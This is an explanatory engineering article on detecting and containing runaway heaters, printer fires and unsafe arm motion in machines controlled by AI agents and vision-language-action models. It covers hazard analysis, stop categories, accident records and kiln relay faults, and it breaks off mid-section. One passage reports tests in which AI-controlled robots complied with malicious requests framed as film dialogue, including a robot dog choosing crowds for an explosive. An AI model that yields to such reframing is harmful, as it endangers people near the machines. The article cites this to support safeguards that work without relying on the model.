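# Runaway heaters, printer fires and unsafe arm motion in AI-controlled machines: how to detect and contain them

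## How a learned model comes to control heat and motion

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some learned models are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, including tools that switch on heaters and start machines. Laboratories use agents to run furnaces, printers and measuring instruments. Others are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Robot makers use VLAs to drive arms and, more recently, whole bodies.

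Most of the physical dangers of AI-controlled machines are older than AI control. A heater can keep heating past the intended temperature, a printer can catch fire, an arm can strike or pin someone, and a machine can keep running after part of it has broken. Most of the protections engineers developed against these dangers still work. Where to put them depends on the route a command takes from the model to the heater or the arm.

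The example is an imaginary bench that holds a small electric kiln, a desktop 3D printer with a heated bed and nozzle, and a six-jointed arm that carries parts between the two machines. An agent on a remote server operates the kiln and the printer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) on a computer beside the bench drives the arm.

### From a request to a heater

When someone types a request to fire ceramic samples at 1,000 °C for half an hour, the agent produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its values (kiln, 1,000 degrees, 30 minutes). A program on the bench computer translates the call into the kiln's own command format and sends it down a cable. This program is usually custom-written. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol between agents and instruments, gives the example of the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Berkeley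 that runs 28 devices of 16 types and needed a hand-coded adapter for each type. With a printer, the command may also pass through the manufacturer's own application, as on the circuit-board bench that Zhou, Hong and colleagues (*JARVIS*, 2026) connected to a language model in the cloud.

The command then reaches the firmware, the program inside the machine that switches heaters and motors many times a second. (Factories often use a programmable controller, an industrial computer built for the same job.) The firmware stores 1,000 °C as its setpoint, or target temperature. It compares the reading from a temperature probe with the setpoint and opens or closes a relay, an electrically operated switch that carries mains current to the heating element. There is no software between the relay and the element, which is a wire that gets hot when current flows through it.

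### From a picture to a joint

The arm's control chain is shorter and much faster. A VLA takes in camera images, the instruction and often the current joint positions, and outputs a set of numbers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of producing them. Some models generate the numbers one after another, as a language model generates words. Others calculate a whole movement in a single pass, or refine it from random noise in several steps. The numbers usually represent target positions for the joints or the gripper. A controller in the arm calculates the motor effort needed to reach them, and a motor drive, the power electronics that feed each motor, regulates the current.

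Many VLAs output a chunk, which is a sequence of future movements calculated from one observation of the scene. The model π0 predicts 50 movements at a time and executes 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot, before it plans again. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), reports that this takes 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively. New images do not change the planned movements during that time unless something interrupts the chunk. A gripper moving at half a metre per second would travel 25 to 40 centimetres before the next plan.

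Even the first movement is based on an old image. If the calculation takes 100 milliseconds and the arm starts a new movement every 20 milliseconds, the image is 100 milliseconds old at the first movement, 120 at the second and 580 at the twenty-fifth. An arm can therefore receive 50 commands a second while the model gets a new image less than twice a second. Gao and colleagues cite two faster VLAs. One answers a request in 73 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and the other revises its movements from new observations every 40 milliseconds.

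### Time scales, and who can still cut the power

The layers of the bench differ in speed by a factor of many thousands. The last column of the table shows what each layer can still do when all the layers above it have failed.

| Layer | Usual time scale | What it can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Seconds to minutes | Request a stop, through every layer below |
| VLA | Tens of milliseconds per calculation; up to about a second between plans | Output a halt, through the arm's controller |
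| Translating program or machine application | Fractions of a second to seconds | Send an "off" command, if the cable and firmware work |
| Firmware or arm controller | Several times a second for heat; about a millisecond for motion | Switch off the heater output or bring the arm to a halt |
| Relay or motor drive | Around ten milliseconds for a relay; under a millisecond for motor current | Interrupt the current, if the part itself is sound |
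| Independent limit | Depends on its sensor | Cut the power whatever the other layers do |

An independent limit is a protection with its own sensor and its own way of cutting power. The kiln needs one because each of its other controls can fail. If the internet connection drops while the kiln is at 1,000 °C, the agent can no longer reach it, and the firmware keeps holding its setpoint unless someone has designed it to shut down when contact is lost. If the firmware freezes, the relay may stay in its last position, which could be "on". If the relay's contacts have welded together, the firmware's "off" command has no effect, and only a second switch in the supply line, tripped by a second sensor, can still cut the power.

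The fast lower layers of a robot's control system can be learned, just as the slow upper ones can. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account of its humanoid, describes a slow reasoning layer, a second layer that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third that commands the actuators 1,000 times a second. The third layer is also a trained network, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Anyone judging a machine like this has to find out which layers are learned, because a layer's speed does not show this. Speed alone does not make a layer safe either, and Gao and colleagues treat the rejection of outdated or unacceptable movements as a separate mechanism that the designer has to add.

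### Feedback, and how it goes wrong

Firmware and arm controllers both work by feedback control. A sensor measures the temperature or position, the controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, and the difference determines the correction. A simple kiln controller closes the relay when the reading is too low and opens it when the reading is too high. A better one varies the share of the time during which the relay is closed, so that the temperature settles instead of swinging. For an arm joint, a common rule is

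torque = *K* × (target angle − measured angle) + *B* × (target speed − measured speed) + *f*

where *K* is the stiffness, *B* the damping, and *f* an extra term that makes up for gravity and friction.

The correction depends on an accurate measurement. If the probe slips out of the kiln chamber, it reads the cool air outside, the difference stays large, and the controller heats at full power even though it is working as designed. This is one cause of thermal runaway, in which heating continues past the intended temperature because the control loop no longer limits it. The arm has a similar problem when a person's body blocks the joint. The measured angle stops changing while the target keeps moving, so the first term of the formula grows and the arm pushes harder until it reaches a torque limit. With a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian and an error of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees),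 that term alone gives 40 newton-metres, or 80 newtons at a point half a metre from the joint.

Engineers distinguish between failures, faults and hazards. A failure is an event in which a part stops doing what it should, as when a relay's contacts weld together. A fault is the condition that results, in this case a relay that cannot open. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a red-hot element next to a cardboard box. A hazard can exist even when nothing is broken, as when someone's hand is in the path of a working robot arm.

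The difference between a failure and a fault matters because a fault can stay hidden. While the kiln is heating, a welded relay behaves just like a good one, and the fault shows only when the firmware first tries to open it. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019) make the same point about motor drives in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute. Without special tests, a fault in the path that shuts off a motor may come to light only when somebody needs the shut-off. The guide therefore calls for testing these paths at fixed intervals and blocking further operation if a test is overdue. For the most demanding class, where testing would disrupt the machine's work, the tests must be at least daily.

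### The safe state differs by machine

After a fault, a machine should go to its safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm. Designers of ordinary machinery normally assume that this means having the power off. For a heater, that is usually right. A kiln can still burn someone hours after it is switched off, but it is no longer being heated.

Without motor power, a robot's upper arm and whatever its gripper holds can drop under gravity. Werner and colleagues therefore consider mechanical brakes indispensable on axes that carry a load against gravity. In the usual design, springs press the brake shut and electricity holds it open, so a power cut applies the brake. But if the arm has pinned someone against the bench, the brakes hold it there, and freeing the person requires a way to release the joints.

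A walking robot is the extreme case, because it needs power just to stand. The established standards rely on removing power, which makes a walking humanoid fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They surrounded a humanoid's work cell with conventional certified safety equipment, which commands the robot to stand still and keep its balance. They could account for everything up to the moment the stop command left the safety controller, but they could not certify the robot's response, because it depends on a balancing program running on a computer not rated for safety.

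*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a learned monitor that estimates whether a fallback controller can still bring the robot to a stable stance, and triggers the stop while that is still possible. The later *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds that in a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. In simulation, its method stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. That is impressive for robotics, but the method still failed from about one start in 28, which is well short of the reliability people expect from an emergency button. The arm on the example bench is bolted down, so it can't lose its balance when stopped.

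### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The examples come from Werner and colleagues.

- **Category 0:** the power goes off at once and the machine coasts. Someone opens a guard, the drive loses its power, and the motor runs down unbraked.
- **Category 1:** the machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it has stopped. A sugar centrifuge whose drum is out of balance needs this, because the drum weighs tons and could break loose if it merely coasted.
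- **Category 2:** the machine brakes under power and the power stays on. On a machine tool, an operator may need to measure a workpiece halfway through the job, and cutting the power would lose the exact position.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the drive power off. Category 0 is the natural choice for the kiln. Category 1 is generally better for the arm, which brakes first and then clamps its joints. Category 2 suits a pause in which someone takes a part from the gripper, but it leaves the motors powered, so a separate safety function has to monitor for movement and cut the power if the arm drifts.

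A Category 1 stop relies on the drive to brake the machine, but the drive may be the faulty part. In the simplest version, a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay and nothing checks what happens before then, so a faulty drive could fail to brake, or even speed up, until the delay runs out. The better version monitors the deceleration and cuts the power as soon as it goes wrong. The machine still coasts after that, so the designer has to decide whether coasting is acceptable or whether the machine also needs a mechanical brake.

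### What a learned model changes

Much of the hazard is the same under any controller. Relays weld shut, contacts wear and probes slip whether or not a learned model is in control, and a limit switch that protects a kiln from its firmware protects it equally well from an agent. A learned model changes the commands the machine receives and who is present when one of them is wrong.

A conventional program sends commands that its author chose in advance. Zhu and colleagues observe that the existing standards for laboratory devices all assume the client already has the exact command to send. A language model instead works out its commands from a goal stated in ordinary words. These commands can be well formed but physically absurd. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) lists a stage tilt of 95 degrees and a negative exposure time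 among the calls that models produce. The wording of a request can also affect whether a model complies. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports tests in which AI-controlled robots rejected openly malicious orders but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film. In one test, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive device.

These were deliberate attempts to trick the models, so they do not measure how often an honest request goes wrong. They do show that a model's refusals cannot replace a limit on the machine. Barez proposes protections that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Few safety engineers would object to that, but whether a learned model may also serve as one of the protective devices is disputed.

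The other change is that people are more often absent. The A-Lab ran for 17 days unattended and made 36 of the 57 compounds it attempted. Many instrument operations last minutes or hours, and agents are attractive because nobody has to sit through them. But when nobody is there to smell hot plastic, notice that the arm sounds wrong and pull the plug, a sensor has to detect those signs and a switch has to cut the power.

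## Listing what can go wrong on a given machine

Whoever builds a machine has to list its hazards before anything runs, because nobody can choose a sensor for a failure they have not thought of. Industry usually works from ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) points out that the standard's procedures are generic and do not deal with the particular problems of robots, so analysts combine it with a more specific method. A machine controlled by a learned model needs both failure mode and effects analysis, which covers the machine part by part, and system-theoretic process analysis, which covers it command by command.

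### The example bench

The kiln on the example bench has 8 kW of heating elements. The printer has a 40 W heater in its nozzle and a heated bed under the print. The arm has 20 kg of moving mass and carries a 2 kg load. The agent is in charge of all three machines, since it also gives the VLA its written instructions. During the day, people load the kiln and clear jams. At night, the room is empty and the agent keeps working.

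The kiln heater is 200 times as powerful as the nozzle heater, but the nozzle heater can overheat much sooner because it only has to warm a small metal block. If the arm and its load, 22 kg in total, all moved at one metre per second, they would have 11 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 22 × 1²), about as much as a one-kilogram hammer that has fallen a little over a metre. The arm's motors can also keep pushing after the impact.

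### Going through the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, every way it can fail, and what each failure does to the machine. The kiln's relay has two main failure modes. It can stick open, so the kiln stays cold and a night's firing is lost, or its contacts can weld shut, so the kiln keeps heating. The temperature probe can break, short-circuit, drift, or slip out of the chamber.

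Many teams then score each line from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. The stuck-open relay might get 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 and the welded one 9 × 4 × 8 = 288, so the team deals with the welded relay first. This method can rank a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a frequent nuisance (4 × 5 × 3 = 60), so it is wise to look at every line with a high severity score, whatever the product.

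The method works well for parts that wear out. A relay behaves much the same on a test rig as in a kiln, and engineers can estimate how often its contacts weld. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that the assumptions behind this kind of analysis hold, or nearly hold, for electromechanical systems. They object to applying it to software and people, whose mistakes are not random failures with a stable probability.

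The worksheet works poorly for a learned model. An analyst can enter "agent sends the wrong temperature" as a failure mode but can't reliably estimate how often it will happen. That depends on what people ask for and what the agent has read, so an error rate measured on one set of requests may not hold for the next.

### Going through the commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of component failures. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps: deciding which losses to prevent and which hazards lead to them, drawing the control structure, finding the commands that could be unsafe, and working out why a person or machine might give them. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for controllers that learn by trial and error, adds a separate step for writing safety requirements.

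STPA uses the word "hazard" more narrowly than most safety engineers do. It means a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and that the machine never needs to be in. A hot kiln does not count, because a kiln has to be hot. A welded relay does not count either, because it is a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards. Four will do for the bench:

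- H1: the kiln or its contents get hotter than they can withstand.
- H2: part of the printer gets hot enough to char or ignite what it touches.
- H3: the arm moves while a person is inside the separation distance, the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop before contact.
- H4: the arm presses on a person and does not let go.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the arm must not move while a person is inside the separation distance." The constraint leaves open whether to use a light curtain, a scanner or a fence, because choosing one too early can hide a better solution. Another constraint should cover the case where prevention fails. If the arm presses on someone, the machine must detect it and release them.

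The control structure is a diagram with commands running down and measurements running up. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, puts management and human operators above the automatic controllers, so the person who schedules the night's work belongs in it too. For each command in the diagram, the analyst then considers four possibilities:

1. Giving the command creates a hazard.
2. Not giving it creates a hazard.
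3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A numeric command can also be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Leveson and Thomas classify these errors under the first possibility, and describe the four possibilities as provably complete.

### Harm with every part intact

Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander to show why all this is needed. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA would not list this accident, because the sensors and the software both worked as designed.

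A learned controller can more easily cause an accident in which nothing has broken, because nobody wrote its rules down and nobody can check them line by line. For example, an agent might fire the kiln with a plastic part inside, or a VLA might move the gripper towards a hand it has mistaken for part of the workpiece. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every component in a control loop can work properly even when the surroundings make the command unsafe. It singles out errors of timing and duration as especially hard for people to correct, because the AI may act much faster than they can. *RL-STPA* gives a similar reason for using STPA on learned controllers, whose behaviour emerges from training. STPA is also used on medical machines, as in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026).

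How much better STPA is than the older methods is debatable. Leveson and Thomas, who developed it, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent support is weaker on the cost. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Participants found the two methods about equally easy to understand and use. They were analysing safety-critical software, which should suit STPA, so it may not have the same advantage on a cabinet full of relays.

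FMEA is still useful for that cabinet. An STPA analyst can find the welded relay by considering why an "off" command might have no effect, but has to think of that possibility, whereas an FMEA analyst finds it by going down the parts list. That list also includes components that ordinary commands don't operate, such as the backup switch in the kiln's supply line, which could have been stuck for a year without anyone noticing.

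Both methods need an extra check for common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the controller and its protection. Leveson and Thomas describe an example from 2013, when two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had predicted that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had valves to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered them. Connecting the kiln's independent limit to the same probe as its controller would be an equivalent mistake.

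A sensible split is to use STPA from the agent down to the firmware, including the messages and people, and FMEA from the firmware down to the heating element and motors.

### Two commands on the bench

The table applies the four possibilities to one command from the agent and one from the VLA.

| How the command is unsafe | Agent sets the kiln temperature | VLA moves the gripper to the printer bed |
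|---|---|---|
| Given | 1,000 °C while the arm is inside the chamber; 1,832 °C because the recipe was in Fahrenheit | Toward a bed with someone's hand on it |
| Not given | No lower setpoint at the end of the half-hour hold | No withdrawal when someone leans in |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Heating starts before the door is shut | The gripper arrives before the nozzle has moved aside |
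| Stopped too soon or kept too long | Heating continues for hours after contact is lost | The arm halts with a hot part over the bed, or keeps pressing after contact |

The last row needs some care with the kiln because the agent's tool call ends almost instantly, but the firmware keeps the setpoint until another message replaces it. An analyst can describe the hazard as heating that lasts too long or as an "off" message that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes to show that either description leads to the same finding.

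A complete heating entry reads: "The agent provides a 1,000 °C setpoint while the arm is inside the chamber (H1)." It contains the source, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because the same setpoint is safe with the arm outside. It must describe the actual state of the machine, not the controller's estimate of it. For example, the context could be "while a hand is on the bed". The camera failing to detect the hand would be a cause, which belongs to the next step.

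The analyst then works out what could lead the agent to send the setpoint. The arm's software may have reported "movement complete" when the planned movements ran out, even though the gripper had snagged on a shelf, or the agent may never have received the arm's position. Either way, a reasonable requirement is an interlock (a device or rule that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds) that keeps the kiln's power off until the door is shut. The arm cannot be inside a chamber with a shut door, so the interlock works regardless of the agent's reasoning.

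The analyst also looks for commands that should make the machine safe but have no effect. For example, if a kiln's relay has welded shut, the kiln keeps heating after the agent sends "off". The translating program still reports success because the kiln accepted the message, so the agent needs a measurement of the current or temperature to detect the failure.

The most difficult entries for the arm concern timing, because the last movements in a chunk can be based on an image more than half a second old. Requiring the model to recognise hands would not remove this hazard, because even a model that does so perfectly may be working from an old image. A faster system has to detect the person and stop the arm.

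An entry stays on the list even if the machine already has a protection against it. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes that the independent limit might fail at the same time as the agent. This makes the list longer, but it also shows which entries depend on a single protection.

### Twelve failures to plan for

The catalogue below combines the results of both methods for the bench. The times are rough estimates, counted from the first sign that a sensor or a person could detect until harm is likely.

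A thermal fuse permanently breaks a circuit when it gets too hot. A watchdog is a timer that stops the machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. A latched fault keeps the machine stopped until a person has inspected and reset it. An exclusion zone is a space that nobody may enter while the arm moves. Lockout means that anyone about to reach into a machine first switches off its power and padlocks the switch.

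| Failure | Cause | First visible sign | Time available | Last line of containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln heats after "off" | Welded relay | Current still flows | Minutes | Independent limit, second switch |
| Kiln heats on a false reading | Probe out of chamber | Full power, little rise | Minutes | Independent limit, own probe |
| Kiln target too high | Wrong number or unit | Setpoint above recipe | Minutes to hours | Independent limit |
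| Kiln fires the wrong load | Agent wrong about contents | Smoke or fumes | Minutes | Smoke detector cuts power |
| Nozzle overheats | Loose sensor, stuck switch | Reading and power disagree | Seconds to minutes | Cutoff on nozzle supply |
| Bed or wiring overheats | Stuck switch, loose connector | Hot plug, smell | Minutes, or none | Thermal fuse, fireproof enclosure |
| Arm strikes a person | Old image, person in path | Person nears the arm | Under a second | Presence sensor, protective stop |
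| Arm traps a person | Arm pushes on after contact | Torque up, joint stalled | Tenths of a second | Force limit, brake release |
| Arm drops its load | Lost grip or power | Grip force falls | Under half a second | Spring-closed gripper, exclusion zone |
| Arm starts during repair | Remote command, tripped sensor | Often none | Tenths of a second | Lockout |
| Machine carries on after a fault | Automatic retry or restart | Fault, then heat or motion | Seconds to hours | Latched fault |
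| Agent loses contact | Network or server failure | Messages stop | Up to hours | Watchdog |

In at least three of these cases (the high target, the wrong load and the strike from an old image), every part of the machine may be working. An FMEA would be most likely to miss these entries.

The time column also shows that some protections are too slow for some faults. A person who gets a phone alert may be able to deal with a lost connection, but not with an overheating nozzle, and certainly not with the arm. The independent limit does not protect against the fault in the last row, because a kiln that holds 1,000 °C all night never trips a limit set above that temperature. Only a watchdog or a maximum firing time will end the firing.

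### How bad, according to the accident record

Records of robot accidents go back far enough to help rank the arm's failures, but they are incomplete, and the ranking depends on which accidents a study was designed to collect.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the main source on U.S. deaths. Layne searched the narratives in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", checked the results by hand, and confirmed 41 deaths. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power struck the person. At least 24 of the deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance, and there may be more because some narratives are too short to include this detail. Where the narrative described the maintenance work, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne writes that many of the strikes happened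 during maintenance but does not give a count.

The total is uncertain. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The difference shows that the count depends heavily on what is classed as a robot. A keyword search alone can also pick up deaths that robots didn't cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list kept by the US workplace safety regulator, includes under the word "robot" both a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another who died of natural causes in April 2023.

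In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 nonfatal robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly involved broken legs and feet. Employers have to report amputations and hospital admissions, so bruises and small cuts hardly appear in the data. Sanders, Şener and Chen call for more structured and detailed descriptions of accidents in the reports.

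Compensation claims also cover minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of claims. Many of the rest were back strains and falls, which have little to do with what a robot's controller does. Six cases of permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million in costs. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, but the researchers could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable count of workers. The data also omit many very large employers, which insure themselves.

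Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 South Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019. In 52% the robot caught or crushed part of the body, and in 36% it collided with the person. Accidents happened almost as often during maintenance (43%) as during operation (46%). Those during operation typically involved something abnormal, such as a worker removing debris without stopping the robot properly. The yearly figures may be unreliable, because the paper names 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents although its data begin in 2009.

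Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often someone entering a dangerous place. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) coded human and robot errors separately in 262 reports. The most common pair was inadequate lockout and a robot that could not detect a person and stop. The same accident can therefore be classified as a careless worker or as a missing sensor, which makes Lee and colleagues' classification less informative than it sounds. Of the two, the builder of a bench can fix only the missing sensor in advance.

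In practice, hazard lists tend to leave out stress and other psychological pressures on the worker. Lee and colleagues examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics companies, which listed 70 hazards between them, and none of the assessments considered these pressures. For a bench machine, filling this gap means adding cases such as a technician on a deadline who finds a jammed print and reaches in while the agent is still running the job.

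*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the bench's problem. It sorts 303 accident reports into seven types, and unexpected activation accounts for more than 60% of them. Faulty commands are a separate type, and sensor and signal errors became more frequent in later years. The 60% is a share of the collected reports, not the chance that a given robot will start unexpectedly. The group's earlier study took most of its cases from a previous collection and added some from OSHA and a web search, which is a reasonable way to find patterns but not to estimate rates. Similarly, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish series of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, most of which happened when a robot moved in a way the worker did not expect.

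For the bench, the top hazards are the arm starting while someone is clearing a jam and the arm trapping a person. They rank just as high when the room is empty at night, because someone could still walk in, and the outcome could be worse because help may come late. In the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, the robot kept working and nobody found the man for another 30 minutes. A collision in open space ranks next, or higher if the arm can reach someone's head. A dropped 2 kg part ranks lower unless it is hot or lands on a person.

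The same record is nearly useless for ranking the heaters. Suresh and colleagues found 36 burn diagnoses and only two claims for fires or explosions, but they searched for robots, and a kiln or printer fire would normally be filed under something else. Product recalls and fire investigations are better evidence for heaters. Until they suggest otherwise, a heater that can start a fire in an empty room belongs at the top of the ranking with the arm that can trap someone, because a fire can reach people elsewhere in the building.

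Almost all these accidents involved conventionally programmed machines. Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and neither he nor Suresh and colleagues report humanoids separately. Nobody has yet made a comparable count of accidents with learned controllers. Unexpected movement may remain the main problem, because a worker can learn the path of a robot that repeats the same program all day, but a VLA may take a different path each time the scene changes, and an agent may start a job that nobody in the room knows about.

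## Kilns and furnaces that do not stop heating

A kiln that fails to switch off usually takes minutes to overheat, which leaves time for a cheap sensor and a switch to cut the power, provided that neither depends on the part that failed. Most of what potters and glass artists have learned about such faults applies directly to benchtop furnaces.

### How fast the temperature climbs

The temperature of the bench kiln depends on the balance between the heat going in and the heat leaking out:

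*C* d*T*/d*t* = *P* − *G*(*T* − *T*a)

*T* is the kiln temperature and *T*a is the room temperature, 20 °C. *P* is the power of the heating elements, 8 kW when the relay is closed. *C* is the heat needed to warm the kiln and its contents by one degree, 60 kJ/K. *G* is the rate of heat loss for each degree the kiln is above room temperature, 5 W/K.

At a steady 1,220 °C, the kiln loses 5 × 1,200 = 6,000 W, and the elements must supply the same amount. The controller gets an average of 6 kW from the 8 kW elements by keeping the relay closed three quarters of the time. If the relay welds shut, the elements run at the full 8 kW and the extra 2 kW heats the kiln. The temperature rises by 2,000 ÷ 60,000 = 0.033 K per second, or 2 K a minute.

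The rise slows because a hotter kiln loses more heat. After *t* minutes the kiln is 400 × (1 − e^(−*t*/200)) K above its setpoint, which is 30 K after about 16 minutes and 100 K after about 58. Left alone, it would approach 1,620 °C, but the elements would probably fail first, since the usual iron-chromium-aluminium heating wire melts at about 1,500 °C.

The temperature runs away faster in a cooler firing. Holding 1,000 °C takes only 4.9 kW, so a welded relay supplies 3.1 kW more than the kiln needs, and the kiln is 30 K too hot after 10 minutes. That may ruin the samples, though the kiln itself is still well within its temperature range.

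The model uses one temperature for the whole kiln, although the elements are hotter than the samples. It also assumes that heat loss rises linearly with temperature, whereas radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Between 1,220 and 1,320 °C, the model's heat loss grows by 8%, but the radiation from a hot surface grows by 30%, so a kiln with a gap around its door would heat more slowly than the model predicts. Other factors that the model omits would make the kiln heat faster. A burning load adds heat, and a mains voltage 5% above normal raises the power by about 10%, which makes the runaway 40% faster in this example.

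Measuring a real kiln is therefore better than trusting these numbers. The share of time the relay is closed during a steady hold gives *G*, and the rate of temperature rise during a few minutes at full power then gives *C*.

### What the display shows

| Cause | Controller's display | Can the controller cut the power? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay welded shut | Reading above setpoint, then an error code | Not through that relay |
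| Solid-state relay failed on | The same | Not through that relay |
| Thermocouple slipped out | Low reading, possibly a slow-heating error | Yes, if an error check trips |
| Thermocouple broken | Thermocouple failure | Yes |
| Thermocouple wired backwards | Reversed-thermocouple error | Yes |
| Setpoint too high or in the wrong unit | A normal firing | Yes, but nothing triggers it |
| Schedule that never ends | A normal hold | Yes, but nothing triggers it |

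The last two rows are the likeliest errors for an agent to cause, and the display gives no warning of either.

### Relays that stay on

A mechanical relay works by pressing two metal contacts together. Each time they separate under load, a small arc melts a little of the metal, and eventually the contacts can fuse. According to Digitalfire, a reference site on ceramics, a kiln's relays switch thousands of times in one firing and are the part most likely to fail.

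In *electric kiln going berserk*, a discussion among glass artists, Ihde describes going to bed while a kiln was cooling, expecting it to be at about 65 °C in the morning, and finding it at 966 °C. Ihde pressed the controller's off button and took a shower, but the temperature was still rising afterwards, so Ihde ran to the basement and cut the power to the kiln. Nobody in the discussion established the cause. One participant suspected a relay, and another described a similar controller that misbehaved after a brief power cut until its owner reset it at the circuit breaker.

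How often relays fail in the "on" position is unclear. In the same thread, one artist reports that four relays in a row visibly stuck closed because the current exceeded their rating. Another contributor had many relay failures in twelve years but never a stuck one, and a third says that a repairer who had replaced hundreds of relays found few if any stuck. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that only a minority of failed relays stick closed and that undersized relays are much more likely to do so.

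Figures for relay life seem to conflict because some are for the moving parts and others are for the contacts. The *Service training manual* from Skutt, a large kiln manufacturer, puts the expected life in the millions of cycles. A contributor to Ihde's thread gives about five million cycles for the mechanism but 100,000 for the contacts at their full 25 amps. At one cycle every ten seconds, the contacts would last 278 hours of firing. Halving the current roughly doubles their life. The bench kiln draws 33 amps at 240 volts, so it needs a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) rated well above that.

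Some kilns divide the power between several relays. Skutt does this even in small kilns, so that one stuck relay cannot over-fire the load. If the bench kiln had two relays switching 4 kW each and one stuck on, the kiln would settle at 820 °C. During a hold at 1,220 °C, the stuck relay would supply 4 of the 6 kW needed and the good relay the rest, so the display would look normal. The fault would show only after the firing, when the kiln stopped cooling at 820 °C. *How often do you change relays on your kilns*, a 2022 discussion among potters, describes kilns that get stuck in the same way at about 1,800 °F (980 °C). An agent that unloads a kiln after a fixed number of hours, without checking the temperature, would miss the fault.

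A solid-state relay switches the current with a semiconductor instead of contacts. It has no moving parts to wear out, but when it burns out, it commonly leaves the circuit closed. One artist in Ihde's thread found solid-state relays far more reliable than mechanical ones and had only one stick closed in 13 years. Skutt pairs solid-state relays with mechanical safety relays in some models, which is sensible because the two types fail for different reasons.

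### Thermocouples that give a false reading

A thermocouple is two wires of different metals joined at the tip. It produces a small voltage that rises with the tip's temperature. In a kiln, the wires oxidise and get thinner with each firing until they crack.

A clean break in the thermocouple circuit is easy to detect because the signal disappears. An older Skutt controller displays "FAIL" and shuts the kiln off. The controller described in Kiln Control's *alarm conditions* aborts the firing and disables all its outputs if the kiln doesn't heat or the input is invalid. Reversed wires are also easy to detect, since the reading falls as the kiln heats. Marjon Ceramics' *Basic Kiln Repair*, a training presentation on Skutt kilns, lists a separate code, E-6, for this fault. An intermittent connection is harder to detect because the reading keeps coming back.

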